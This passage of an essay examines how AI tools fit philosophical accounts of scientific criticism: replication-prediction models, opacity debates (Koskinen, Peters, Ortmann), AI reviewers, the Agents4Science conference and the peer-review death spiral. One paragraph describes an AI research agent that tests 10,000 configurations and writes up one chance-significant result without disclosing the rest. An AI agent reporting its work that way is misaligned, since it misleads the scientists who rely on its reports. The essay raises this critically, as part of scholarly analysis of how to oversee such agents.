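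Scientists have already criticised the model used in the 2023 follow-up. In *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers*, Wu, Yang and Uzzi (2023) trained the model on 388 papers and used it to score more than 14,000. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023), in *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, obtained the data and part of the code and rebuilt the model. They found 37 duplicate entries and three papers with contradictory labels. When they corrected these and adjusted the model, its accuracy was 70 per cent, slightly above the published 68, so the errors had not created the result. But the scores also rose with the number of nouns in a paper, which has nothing to do with whether its findings are true. *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability*, an AI Snake Oil post by people who co-wrote the Crockett letter,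 adds that authors could raise their scores by changing their style.

The team published a reply that, according to the same post, avoided the substance of the criticism. Other researchers did respond to it. *The Language of Non Replicable Research* cites both letters and adds measures of writing style that people can interpret. This comes close to what Longino means by uptake, and it began with two outsiders who could inspect the data.

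Such checks are still needed. In *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) built three AI systems to predict experts' judgements of whether claims would replicate. The systems matched the spread of those judgements modestly well but could not distinguish claims that replicated from those that did not. The third round of a public contest open to language models and AI agents used a new source of studies. According to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*, the teams' predictions may have been anchored to earlier replication rates, which were about 10 percentage points too high for the new studies. The round had only 41 studies, but its organisers could compare the predictions with outcomes.

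### Who decides what a measure is for?

Reiss thinks the public should settle the purpose of measures that inform policy, for example whether an inflation index should track living standards or the price of a fixed basket. Longino instead lets scientific communities debate their own goals as well as their methods. Lee follows Longino, so by democratising AI evaluation tools she mainly means opening their design and use to argument among scientists.

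The replication models could affect government decisions. The American defence research agency DARPA funded a programme to give studies confidence scores, partly so that government agencies would know how far to rely on social science. Zimmer (2026) reports in The New York Times that the programme manager had imagined a kind of credit score. How much evidence a government needs before it acts is partly a political question, and scientists have no special authority over it. But voters can hardly choose among thirteen measures of replication. It would be sensible for the public to say which decisions the scores should inform and for scientists to debate which measure best suits those decisions. Longino's view allows this, since she accepts that people outside a community can evaluate its work.

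### Ratti on human control

Under Lee's norm, scientists should criticise their tools, but they need enough control over a tool to do so. In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) adapts two conditions from a debate about who is responsible for what autonomous weapons do. Under the tracking condition, a method or instrument must respond to standards that the relevant scientific community accepts. Under the tracing condition, at least one scientist must be able to follow how it works in terms the discipline recognises.

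Ratti illustrates both with the polymerase chain reaction, a routine technique for copying DNA. Biologists satisfy tracking by checking each step against current benchmarks, and tracing by explaining how the steps produced the final result. Control comes in degrees, so a system can do well on one condition and badly on the other. High accuracy does not guarantee tracking. For example, an image classifier may identify cancers correctly by using non-medical information accidentally left in the images, which no oncologist would accept as a reason for the diagnosis.

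Humphreys, whose test for instruments appeared earlier, fears that machine learning pushes people out of the centre of science. Ratti thinks he overstates this. In cancer genomics, researchers may be unable to use a model to explain how a tumour develops, but they can still check its tumour classifications against clinical and laboratory measures. People also make many of the choices that shape a model. For instance, they must decide whether missing a tumour is worse than raising a false alarm, then train and assess the model accordingly. Others can object to that decision without understanding how the model works internally.

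However, Ratti argues that the tools influence scientists' aims. Molecular biologists have traditionally wanted to explain mechanisms. Machine learning is better at prediction and classification, so a field that adopts it may come to favour those aims without anyone arguing for the change. Ratti concludes that human control can only be partial.

### When the system picks the question

The view is harder to defend if an AI system both chooses the hypotheses and judges the results. A scientist who uses a tool normally knows what she wants from it and can notice when it does something else. If the system picks the question, she may not learn the purpose of the work until she reads the finished paper, if at all.

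The change can also make a judging tool's approvals much less reliable, even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose a tool approves 80 per cent of sound claims and 20 per cent of unsound ones. If human researchers make 100 claims and 40 are sound, the tool approves 32 of the sound claims and 12 of the 60 unsound ones, so 73 per cent of its approvals are sound. If an AI investigator then produces 1,000 claims and only 50 are sound, the tool approves 40 sound claims and 190 unsound ones, so only 17 per cent of its approvals are sound.

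If the investigator and the judge come from the same model, they may share background assumptions. Both might assume that hormones cause behaviour, and scientists would see only results that the judge had approved. Scientists would find it even harder to criticise the system for questions it never considered, because they would have no paper to examine.

Defenders of the tool view have a good reply, which is that people can criticise an AI investigator's work without overseeing every step. The director of a large laboratory doesn't choose every experiment, but she can set its aims, question how her staff choose problems, and reject their conclusions. Similarly, people could require an AI investigator to keep a public list of the questions it considered and dropped, and have human researchers test a random sample of its results, including some that the judge rejected. In the example, a random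 sample of 50 approved claims would contain about 9 sound ones, compared with about 36 at the old rate, so researchers could see that something was wrong without reading all 1,000 claims.

This reply changes what "tool" means. The system counts as one only because people outside it set its aims and can refuse its results, since it no longer carries out a step that a scientist chose. OpenAI says people still set the priorities for its automated research intern, so the requirement that people set the aims can be met today. Whether they can refuse the results depends on their checking enough of the work themselves. For example, Anthropic's figure for how much of its research Claude leads rests on ratings by the company's own models, and outsiders would need the underlying cases to test it.

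Random checks can reveal a bad success rate, but not an assumption that the human checkers share with the system, and they won't stop the slow change of aims that Ratti describes. They also take a lot of time. *Scientific slop*, a 2026 paper on AI and genomics, warns that AI systems can add findings to the literature faster than scientists can verify them, and criticises universities for giving little credit for replication. In its hypothetical example, a researcher spends six months reproducing one important finding. At that pace, checking the sample of 50 would take one person 25 years.

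## The view that no one can answer for opaque AI results

Checking a sample of an AI system's results shows how often the system is right, but not how it reached a particular result, which a critic may want to know. Inkeri Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that many AI systems reach their results in ways nobody can explain, so nobody can take full responsibility for those results. Koskinen is writing about trust between scientists, not Longino's conditions, but if nobody can explain or take responsibility for a result, it is unclear who would respond to criticism of it.

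### Trust, reliance and opacity

Koskinen's argument has four premises: (1) scientists who work together have to trust one another; (2) people can trust only agents who can answer for what they do; (3) scientists may use an instrument they don't understand if they can trust somebody who does; and (4) some AI systems are opaque, meaning that no amount of study would let a person trace the steps that led to their output. It follows that scientists who depend on such a system rely on it blindly, because there is nobody they can trust to understand it. The best available account of how scientists produce knowledge together does not cover this kind of reliance.

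The case for trust goes back to Hardwig's point that specialists have to accept one another's results. Peer review and good records reduce the need for trust, but Koskinen points out that both depend on honest reviewers and record-keepers.

Following the philosopher Annette Baier, she distinguishes trust from reliance by whether betrayal is possible. A meteorologist is disappointed if her barometer sticks, but betrayed if a colleague invents readings. Researchers need more than reliance on one another because they constantly make choices their colleagues never see, such as how readily to count an ambiguous scan as a tumour. Making these choices means weighing one kind of harm against another, and the team has to trust that each member has done so acceptably.

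Scientists using a complicated microscope could traditionally trust the people who designed it, just as people crossing a bridge trust its engineers. Humphreys argued in 2009 that computing had changed this. He called a process essentially opaque to a person if that person's nature makes it impossible to know everything about the process that bears on knowledge. A biologist who doesn't understand her microscope can take a course in optics, but no course would let anyone follow all the operations inside a large neural network, not even the people who built it.

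Koskinen illustrates the danger with a small, colourful sticker that Tom Brown and colleagues designed to make image classifiers report a toaster, almost regardless of what else is in the picture. It is not entirely clear why the sticker works. A scientist would notice if a classifier called a seagull a toaster, but she might never notice a subtler mistake with an equally strange cause.

Testing the classifier thoroughly would not satisfy Koskinen, because tests justify reliance and she is asking about trust. She also considers treating the scientist and the system as a single extended agent, with the scientist answering for the whole, much as people answer for what they remember without knowing how memory works. She replies that science doesn't accept memory on those terms either. Historians check recollections against other evidence, and scientists have to justify their claims publicly,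 however they came to believe them. If a claim comes from an opaque system, they may be able to offer only a rough reconstruction of what the system did.

This reply also limits the argument to results that scientists accept because an opaque system produced them. Koskinen agrees that opaque AI is harmless when it only suggests hypotheses that scientists then justify by other means. By the same reasoning, opacity does not matter for the OpenAI results that have a sound Lean proof. Koskinen also sets aside opacity that comes from trade secrets, since a company could end it by publishing.

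### The exchange with Peters

Uwe Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that many of the AI models scientists use are transparent, and that simpler models often perform as well as opaque ones. His main objection, though, is to Koskinen's account of taking responsibility, which requires a full understanding of how a system works internally. Peters thinks it is enough to be able to design, monitor and control the system so that it is reliable and its design follows accepted procedures.

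Peters compares the developer of an AI system to the parent of a three-year-old. The child's brain is more complex than any existing AI, and the parent often has no idea why the child did something but is still responsible for the damage. Peters adds that Koskinen's standard would rule out trusting human researchers, whose minds are opaque even to themselves. It would also let AI companies disown a system's errors on the grounds that nobody understands it.

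Koskinen responded in *We Still Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (2024). *Living with Uncertainty* (Peters 2024) quotes her as granting that developers are morally, and in some cases legally, responsible for their tools. But she denies that they can take informed epistemic responsibility, which would require someone who can describe, on request, the basis of a classification and the criteria for individual cases. This is a good answer to the example of the child, because a parent can pay for a window the child broke without vouching for what the child says.

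Peters answered that developers are also responsible for their systems' epistemic qualities. They choose the training data, test the model, find features it should not be using, and retrain it. That seems right about developers, but a scientist who uses a company's model usually cannot retrain it, so even by Peters's weaker standard she cannot take responsibility for how it works. The company could, but it may know nothing about her study. Peters would close this gap with formal agreements in which developers and scientists record why a system suits a given task, and independent auditors check it.

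Peters's argument about human minds is harder to assess. He notes that a radiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease can point to protein deposits on the scan and cite her training and her record. Nobody can confirm that these actually led her to the diagnosis, but other doctors accept them as reasons. Explainable AI, a family of methods for finding which features of an input influenced a model's output, can supply something similar. Koskinen objects that such explanations are reconstructions after the fact and don't let researchers check whether individual classifications were acceptable. Peters replies that the radiologist's explanation may be a reconstruction too, and that developers can test an explanation of a model's output by covering the highlighted part of an image and seeing whether the model does worse.

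Suppose a network classifies 1,000 brain scans as diseased or healthy and gets 90 per cent right. When its developers cover the region containing the protein deposits, accuracy drops to 60 per cent, so the network was using that region. A critic suspects that it also recognises which hospital each scan came from, which would help it classify the scans because one hospital treats mostly severe cases. The developers cover the hospital's name in the corner of the image, and accuracy stays at 90 per cent. This doesn't settle the question, because the network may also recognise the hospital by the grain of its scanner's images, and then covering the name alone would change nothing. A better test would use scans from hospitals where the disease is equally common.

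The example partly supports Peters, because the developers can investigate the objection without tracing the network's calculations. But the test covers only the feature somebody thought to hide, and its result can be misleading even for that feature. Peters concedes that no single method is foolproof and that current methods may need much improvement. He asks for a combination of methods, expert validation and continued monitoring.

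He also argues that some uncertainty is unavoidable, since all empirical science draws conclusions from incomplete evidence. Trust should therefore come in degrees, and scientists might trust AI-based research somewhat less than purely human research. This view is more plausible than Koskinen's demand for full understanding. But as with the liver drugs, researchers may not know a system's error rate on unfamiliar cases, and then they cannot tell how much to lower their trust.

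### Trusting the testers

Jakob Ortmann's *Of Opaque Oracles* (2025) moves responsibility from the people who build a system to the people who test it. He uses AlphaFold 2 as a counterexample to Koskinen. He argues that scientists do not need to trust the system or find someone who understands it if trustworthy researchers have run tests that establish its reliability for the context in question. The assessors in the CASP protein contest can explain every step of their scoring, even though nobody can explain the predictions.

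Ortmann's proposal keeps the trust between people that Koskinen considers essential, and it fits how biologists responded to AlphaFold. *Scientific slop* observes that they adopted it without asking whether predicting structures should remain a human task. When DeepMind at first restricted access to AlphaFold 3, they protested over their ability to reproduce results, and the company released the code only after pressure from the community.

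But Ortmann's answer applies only to the kinds of cases that were tested. If a drug company uses AlphaFold for proteins unlike those in the CASP contest, the company's own scientists have to answer for that decision.

Some writers speak of trusting the systems themselves. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) calls an AI agent epistemically trustworthy if it is competent, is falsifiable, behaves virtuously, and works within institutions that let people verify its output. On Koskinen's definitions, people would still be relying on such an agent rather than trusting it, however well it behaved, because it cannot take responsibility and so cannot betray them.

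### What opacity adds to large collaborations

Science had a version of this problem before AI, since nobody could defend the whole of a large physics experiment like those Hardwig described. The philosophers Winsberg, Huebner and Kukla called this a crisis of accountability in *Accountability and Values in Radically Collaborative Research* (2014). They argued that such collaborations need a model of their own social organisation, including how members' conflicting interests and values affect the results. Humphreys compared relying on an opaque simulation to teamwork in which no single person understands the whole process.

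The resemblance is only partial. A critic of a physics paper can ask who calibrated the detector, and that person can explain what she did or at least produce her notes. Others can explain the statistics and the simulations, so critics can in principle collect the full explanation from several people. A neural network's parts are weights set by an automatic training procedure, and nobody chose any one of them for a reason. Researchers can sometimes discover what a group of weights does, but only by studying the network as they would a natural object. In practice the difference is smaller, because people leave projects, forget why they made a decision or never write down their reasons.

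*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) considers the objection that science has always depended on other people's understanding, so depending on AI may be no different. It replies that those who make judgements must also answer to the community. Developers can do this, it argues, but current AI systems cannot, since they have no reputation to lose and the community cannot sanction them as it does its members. This leaves open whether future systems could.

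AI agents that carry out whole projects also create a more ordinary kind of opacity. According to *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026), scientists use laboratory meetings, mentoring and questions to find out how their colleagues reason. They can question an agent too, but its answers may not reflect how it reasoned. The paper gives the example of an agent that explores 10,000 configurations of an experiment overnight. If none of them reflected a real effect and each had a 5 per cent chance of appearing significant, about 500 would appear so. The agent could write up one of these in a paper with clear methods and correct code, and readers would not know about the other 9,999.

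A complete automatic log would reveal them, so this is not opacity in Humphreys's sense. It is much easier to fix than opacity, but it may be the more pressing problem, because it can spoil work even when every published step is open to inspection.

Some researchers already avoid relying on AI for judgements they would have to defend. In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026), participants talked through their reasoning as they worked. They limited their use of AI for deciding whether literature was relevant or correct, because the AI's confident tone hid how uncertain such judgements are.

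### Does Longino need an accountable individual?

Koskinen's argument is about trust and Longino's is about criticism, so what either implies for the other has to be inferred. Uptake is the condition most obviously at risk, since an author who cannot explain a result seems unable to respond to objections. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy words it, uptake shows in how belief changes across a community, and no particular person has to reply.

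Scientists regularly assess results when the person responsible can no longer answer questions. Gregor Mendel had been dead for half a century when the statistician Ronald Fisher argued in 1936 that Mendel's data on peas fitted his theory suspiciously well. Geneticists argued about the charge for decades, but they kept Mendel's laws because many other experiments supported them. Mendel's critics couldn't question him, but they could read his published methods and repeat his experiments.

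*The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* goes further in the same direction. It draws on the philosopher Alexander Bird, who thinks a scientific community can know something that none of its members knows, to explain how an opaque system can contribute to knowledge. Longino could accept that knowledge belongs to communities, but she would still ask whether a community that relies on an opaque system had exposed its assumptions to criticism, which opacity makes harder to do.

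Suppose biologists sort 10,000 images of cells into damaged and healthy, using a written rule that a cell is damaged if its membrane is broken. A critic objects that swollen cells are damaged too, even with the membrane intact, so the team revises the rule and sorts the images again. A second team uses a neural network that learned from examples. The network may have picked up the same rule, but the rule is not written down anywhere, so the critic can discover it only by suspecting that the network misclassifies swollen cells and testing it on some. The community can then respond to the criticism, as the first team did, by correcting the training examples or no longer using the network for this purpose.

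So Longino's account does not seem to require an individual who can answer for the whole result, and Koskinen's argument does not show that opaque AI makes effective criticism impossible. Longino's account does require critics who can find the assumptions behind a result, and people with both the power and a reason to act on what the critics find. If a company owns the network and withholds its weights and training examples, the biologists can still test it from outside and refuse to use it, but only the company can correct it.

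## The view that AI systems can take part in criticism

On the fourth view, an AI system can be a participant in science, meaning a member of a scientific community who can give reasons, answer criticism, and gain or lose standing by doing so. A language model can at least produce an answer when asked why it classified a swollen cell as healthy, whereas a network that sorts images of cells can't be asked. A language model can also read a paper and raise objections. The view counts a system as a participant if it does these things well enough.

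### What a participant has to do

Longino's conditions apply to communities, but they also imply requirements for members. Journals can publish criticism only if some members give reasons. Uptake requires enough members to respond to objections based on their content, and under tempered equality, members' standing depends partly on how well they do this. Whether an AI system could do all this may depend on whether it has a mind, a lasting identity or a stake in the outcome.

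Giving reasons seems to require the least. Suppose an AI reviewer tells the hormone laboratory that its data would look the same if fighting raised the animals' hormone levels. The objection is just as good if nothing in the system understands it, because the researchers can check it against their own data. Authors already have to judge anonymous referees' reports by their content. Whether the reviewer has a mind might matter if the researchers had to take its word for something, such as an experiment only the reviewer had seen.

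Answering criticism requires some continuity. The laboratory injects the hormone, the animals fight more, and the AI reviewer withdraws its objection. A month later another laboratory reports the same experiment, and a fresh copy of the model makes the original objection as if nobody had ever answered it. Miller and Pinto's researcher did much the same when he gave his paper to a new audience without mentioning the criticism, although he at least remembered it. A file of past exchanges, which the model reads before each review, could fix this. So a record can do the work of a lasting identity, but somebody has to keep it. (A model that gives way to anyone who insists has not answered criticism either.)

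Standing is harder for an AI system to establish. A journal can count how often a model's objections prove sound and stop using the model if they rarely do. But laboratories also discard inaccurate thermometers, so being dropped for unreliability does not make something a participant. A participant loses standing for ignoring criticism as well as for being wrong, so the journal would also have to record how the model handled replies. Even then, the model has no obvious reason to care about its standing. A human referee with a reputation to protect has a motive to be careful before anyone checks her work. With an AI reviewer, the owner has that motive, because it may lose customers. An AI system could therefore meet these requirements without a stake of its own, but only if people keep the records and act on them.

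### The dispute among scientists

Scientists disagree about whether language models resemble colleagues. *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* (Binz, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) contains four groups' answers to its title question and their replies to one another.

Eric Schulz and five co-authors compare a language model to a research assistant or doctoral student. They argue that models make mistakes, plagiarise and fabricate, as people do, and that science already has rules for dealing with this. The group had GPT-4 write the first draft of its contribution from meeting notes. It cites a study in which researchers received GPT-4's comments on their own work as evidence that models can review papers. About 57 per cent found the comments helpful or very helpful, and 82 per cent found them more useful than the feedback of at least some human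 reviewers. The second figure is weaker evidence, since a researcher need only have had one useless human review to agree.

Schulz's group still makes human authors responsible for everything the model contributes. The group's "collaborator" is therefore less than a participant, because it can give reasons but the human authors have to answer for them.

Emily Bender, Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West reply that a language model represents patterns of words, not the information people get from reading the words. Nobody intends what it outputs, and it cannot take responsibility for a mistake. They see science as a conversation among scientists, so they think a researcher who has a model write her peer review has abandoned her duty to a colleague.

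Some of this is about ability, and the article's evidence on that is old. Its introduction reports that the best models failed to multiply two four-digit numbers, but systems now produce proofs that Lean accepts. The point about intention would hold however capable models became, but it does not make a model's objections worthless. For example, an author has to correct a sign error even if a model found it.

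Intention matters more when an objection is unclear and the author needs to know what the critic meant. Marco Marelli and colleagues, who take a middle position, point out that one can question a human assistant's reasons, learn her values and decide whether to trust her. They argue that language models lack introspection and that scientists cannot tell when the models will go wrong. Errors are, they say, especially hard to predict at the edges of knowledge, where a critic would be most useful.

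Matthew Botvinick and Samuel Gershman would keep AI as a tool even if it could do everything a scientist does. They think people should choose which problems science works on, because the choice depends on values that change over time, and people should govern how those values change. They also want human understanding to remain a goal of basic science. In their view, only agents who control their own actions and voluntarily submit to rules can be held accountable. Extending accountability to AI systems would mean treating those systems as persons, which Botvinick and Gershman expect to have bad consequences.

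This position is about what people should allow, so improvements in AI models would not refute it. But it is compatible with AI contributing criticism. Botvinick and Gershman accept that AI may help people deliberate, so a model could produce an objection, for example that a field neglects some question, and people could decide whether the objection was right.

In his philosophy master's thesis, *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) offers a way to proceed without settling whether AI systems are colleagues. Philosophers usually hold that testimony requires an intention to communicate, which Bell presumes current systems lack. Some would revise the definitions. Rico Hauswald, for example, counts anything as an epistemic authority if it indicates the truth strongly enough for people to adopt the belief it supports. Bell objects that a tree's rings would then be an authority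 on its age. Bell instead proposes reasoning about an AI system as if it were a human testifier, without claiming that it is one.

Bell uses the philosopher Mary Hesse's account of analogies in science to test when a conclusion about people carries over to an AI system. It does if the system shares the features that support the conclusion and no known difference interferes. For example, someone choosing between two human experts looks at their track records, their interests and whether other experts agree. AI systems have counterparts to all of these, so similar advice applies. But Bell also lists differences, including that AI systems lack beliefs, aren't vulnerable to the consequences of their judgements and can't be proper targets of resentment.

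The test has mixed results when applied to Longino's conditions. An objection is worth answering because of its content and perhaps the critic's record, and an AI system can supply both. But it lacks a human referee's motive to be careful. So scientists should answer an AI reviewer's objections much as they would a person's, without assuming that it took the same care.

### A conference of AI authors and reviewers

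At Agents4Science, an online conference on 22 October 2025, AI systems had to be the main authors and also did most of the reviewing. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025), the organisers' account, records 315 submissions, of which they rejected 62 as incomplete. Three AI reviewers scored each of the other 253 for soundness, significance, clarity and originality, and human experts also assessed the 79 with the highest scores. The conference accepted 48 papers, according to Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents' ability to do science* (2025). *The Denario project* (2025), which describes the system behind one accepted paper, counts five of the 48 as fully AI-generated.

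Human experts could reject papers that the AI reviewers had scored highly, but they could not overturn the low scores of the bottom 174 papers, because they did not assess them. A sound paper that challenged a common assumption could have been among those. However, Agents4Science's *Paper Submissions* page includes the reviews and scores for rejected papers too, so outsiders can look for such cases.

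The Agents4Science conference left out rebuttal and revision to keep the process simple, so AI authors received objections but never had to answer them. The event therefore tested whether AI systems can give reasons, but not whether they can respond to criticism. It also didn't establish how good the reviews were. Smithsonian magazine reported that Margaret Mitchell, who studies AI ethics at Hugging Face, cautioned that how to evaluate AI agents is still an open research question.

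### How well AI systems judge ideas

In a much larger study, *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked working scientists to assess ideas from AI systems. They collected 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, extracted each paper's research question and background, and removed cases that gave away the authors' own hypotheses. They had 26 language models from eight developers propose hypotheses, then asked the papers' authors to rate five proposals each for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to adopt them. 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings.

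Human authors seldom proposed null hypotheses, which state that something has no effect, and every model proposed them even less often, including two systems designed for extended research. Bao and colleagues think the likely cause is the literature the models learned from. Journals publish few null results, so many failed experiments are recorded only in notebooks and people's memories. A critic of the hormone laboratory who never asks whether the hormone has any effect is missing an obvious objection. Still, proposing a null hypothesis is different from criticizing a paper, and a model that seldom proposes one unprompted might do so when told to look for weaknesses.

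In another part of the study, which comes closer to reviewing, three models, from Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI, rated the proposals using the same rubric as the authors. The correlation with the authors' ratings never exceeded 0.35, so the models' ratings accounted for at most about 12 per cent of the variation in the authors' ratings. All three models rated most ideas a little above the middle of the scale. Encouraging them to use extreme scores increased the standard deviation by only 0.33 on a nine-point scale.

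These ratings were also bad at predicting which of two ideas an author had rated higher. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right about novelty only 30 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right half the time, so the method probably counted equal scores as wrong. When the researchers asked the models directly which idea was better, accuracy rose to between 53 and 61 per cent. Two reviewers at the same conference agree about which of two papers is better 61 per cent of the time, so the models were not far below people. But the models' answers changed when the researchers asked the same question in different words, which is a serious fault in a critic.

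Agreement with authors is a doubtful measure of criticism, because the authors rated ideas like their own as more likely to be true and were more willing to adopt them. Longino wants referees to bring another point of view, which would sometimes lead a good referee to disagree with authors. The same doubt applies to the remedy that Bao and colleagues tested. They trained a small open model on the scientists' ratings, and it predicted biologists' preferences about novelty 69 per cent of the time by learning their current taste, along with any assumptions behind it. The researchers acknowledge that the way communities revise their taste is harder to reproduce.

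Bao and colleagues also examined about 39 million papers in medicine and social science. The share of papers with no null claim in the abstract had been falling, but it rose after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They attribute the rise to AI use. The timing is consistent with that, but the pandemic also changed medical research in those years. The models in the survey were mostly from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o and o3, so newer ones may do better.

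### Are many systems many perspectives?

If AI systems become good critics, journals could run hundreds of them at little cost. The main objection is that hundreds of AI critics might represent only a few points of view. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, compare the danger to planting a single crop, which is efficient but vulnerable to disease. They warn of a "monoculture of knowers", in which one standpoint, with its values and assumptions, comes to dominate research.

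Messeri and Crockett argue that, in the past, scientists from similar backgrounds mistook their shared standpoint for no standpoint at all, and the mistake became visible only after people from other backgrounds joined. They cite Longino's 1990 book among the works on how standpoints influence research. They fear that scientists will repeat this mistake with AI reviewers, because people expect a machine to be free of favouritism. An AI system has the standpoints of its training data and developers, but scientists may believe that it has none or that it can represent everyone's, which Messeri and Crockett call the illusion of objectivity. They argue that better systems would not remove the danger, because people trust a system more when it is more convincing.

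The value of extra reviewers depends on how much their errors overlap. If three reviewers each miss 30 per cent of the serious flaws in a set of papers, and their errors are independent, 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7 per cent of the flaws get past all three. If their errors coincide exactly, 30 per cent get past all three, and the second and third reviewers catch nothing that the first missed.

A more realistic case lies in between. In 200 of the papers, the flaw depends on an assumption that all three reviewers share, so all three miss it. Each reviewer independently misses the flaw in one in eight of the other 800 papers, or 100, so the individual error rate is still 30 per cent.

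| How the reviewers' errors are related | Flawed papers that all three miss |
|---|---|
| Independent | 27 |
| Shared assumption behind 200 flaws | about 202 |
| Identical | 300 |

Testing the reviewers one at a time would not distinguish these cases, because each reviewer misses 300 papers in every case. Adding more reviewers with the same assumption would never bring the number of papers missed by every reviewer below 200.

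Bao and colleagues' results suggest that current models share some weaknesses. Models from eight developers all neglected null hypotheses, and models used as judges, from three developers, all avoided extreme scores. Ideas for the same paper were most alike among models that answer without first working through a problem. This is indirect evidence, since models can have similar ideas without missing the same flaws. A more direct test would be to plant flaws in papers and count how often different models miss the same ones.

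Shared errors also affect whole fields. In a simulation by Bao and colleagues, each study's result is the sum of the true effect, a bias shared by studies that use AI, and the study's own error. Averaging many studies reduces the individual errors but leaves the shared bias. A mixture of human and AI work did best, with less AI in fields that already had many studies. The researchers assumed these harms when they built the simulation, so it shows how AI could make a field less accurate, but not how likely that is.

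### Ways to make AI critics differ

One reply is to use AI reviewers from rival developers. The Agents4Science conference did this, with reviewers based on OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. But Bao and colleagues found no evidence that models from the same company had more similar ideas than models from different companies, possibly because developers now use similar designs and training data. Using rival developers' models may therefore add less variety than expected. According to *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), the conference also guided all three reviewers with sample reviews from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, which probably made their standards more alike.

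Another option is to assign roles, for instance by telling one model to review as a statistician and another as a field biologist. Bao and colleagues similarly gave each judge a persona based on a scientist's own ideas. The personas usually brought the ratings slightly closer to the scientist's, but they did not significantly improve the best judge's ratings and sometimes made judgements of novelty worse. Assigned roles may still help, because the test measured how well a model could imitate one person, not whether models in different roles would find different flaws.

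Varying how models are trained has somewhat better support. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, proposed a wider range of ideas than other models, although they still neglected null hypotheses. Judge models trained only on biologists' ratings or only on social scientists' ratings also did slightly better in those fields than a judge trained on everyone's ratings. So training on different communities' judgements can produce critics that reflect those communities' different assumptions.

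Human reviewers also share assumptions, and an AI system can add a perspective that a human panel lacks. Marelli and colleagues note that a language model can draw on more literature than any one researcher. If every expert on hormones and aggression assumes that hormones are causes, a review from a model trained on overcrowding research might be the only one to mention that crowded cages could explain the aggression. This supports including one AI reviewer much more strongly than it supports counting ten AI reviewers as ten separate perspectives.

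How many additional flaws a reviewer catches depends on who is already on the panel. In the example with the shared assumption, a fourth AI reviewer of the same kind would catch only one or two of the 202 flaws that the first three missed. A human reviewer who misses half of all flaws, but whose errors are unrelated to those of the AI reviewers, would catch about 100. A journal that chose reviewers by individual accuracy would pick the fourth AI system.

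## Venues for criticism when AI writes the papers and the reviews

Longino's first condition is that a community has recognised venues for criticism, and she also wants communities to value criticism much as they value original research. Human science fell short on both long before language models. *Reimagining Peer Review Process Through Multi-Agent Mechanism Design* (2026) notes that publishing leads to tenure and promotion, while reviewing brings almost no reward. Many journals keep reviews confidential, so readers never learn what the referees objected to. *Emerging trends in peer review* (2015) cites two experiments in which reviewers preferred papers with positive results even though the methods were identical, and it reports complaints of a bias against replication studies. Excluding replications is especially harmful on Longino's account, because a failed replication is a criticism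 of an earlier paper.

### More papers than reviewers can read

Language models have made papers much easier to write. Kusumegi and colleagues, in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026), link the use of these models to growth in scientific output. Jessica Hullman, in *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (June 2026), relayed reports that ACL, a conference on language processing, had received more than 17,000 papers in its latest submission round, up from about 10,000 in the round before. TMLR, a machine learning journal, used to get 500 submissions about every 60 days and now gets that many every 19 days.

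*AI-Assisted Reviewing is Necessary for Avoiding the Review Death Spiral* (Liu and Tan, 2026) counts 490 submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2017 and 11,672 in 2025. ICLR itself reports 19,525 for 2026. The only available figure for 2027 is an unofficial 60,000, from a social-media post by Hiemstra (2026).

AI cannot explain all of this growth. Liu and Tan note that publications across all fields rose by 47 per cent between 2016 and 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that period. ICLR's organisers say that much of the growth in machine learning came before AI tools could do substantial research work. Whatever the cause, the conference needs people to review the papers. In 2026, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, about four each. At the same rate, 60,000 submissions would need about 55,000 reviewers.

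### The review death spiral

Bergstrom and Gross (2026) use a mathematical model in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* to explain why a venue cannot simply ask its reviewers to work harder. In the model, an elite journal has a fixed number of places, and authors have a rough idea of how good their papers are. Submitting takes effort and delays publication elsewhere. If *c* is the value an author loses this way and *v* is the value of acceptance, authors submit only if their chance of acceptance is greater than *c*/*v*. Reviewers give each paper a score equal to its true quality plus a random error, and the journal accepts the highest-scoring papers until it is full.

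In this model, authors screen out their weaker papers for the journal, but only while reviewers are accurate. In an invented field, authors write 20 strong papers, 30 middling ones and 50 weak ones, and the journal has room for 20. Authors gain ten times as much from acceptance as they lose by submitting, so they submit a paper if its chance of acceptance is above 10 per cent.

| | Accurate reviewers | Inaccurate reviewers |
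|---|---|---|
| Chance for a strong paper | 80% | 40% |
| Chance for a middling paper | 13% | 20% |
| Chance for a weak paper | 2%, so its author keeps it back | 12%, so its author submits it |
| Papers to review | 50 | 100 |
| Strong papers accepted | 16 | 8 |

When reviewers become less accurate, the journal has twice as many papers to review. Its editors must then give each reviewer more work or recruit less qualified ones, which lowers accuracy again. That improves the odds for even weaker papers, so their authors submit them too. Bergstrom and Gross call the result a "peer-review meltdown". Liu and Tan call it the "review death spiral", a name that OpenAIReview's *AI-assisted Reviewing is Necessary and Should be Open* credits to Jon Kleinberg.

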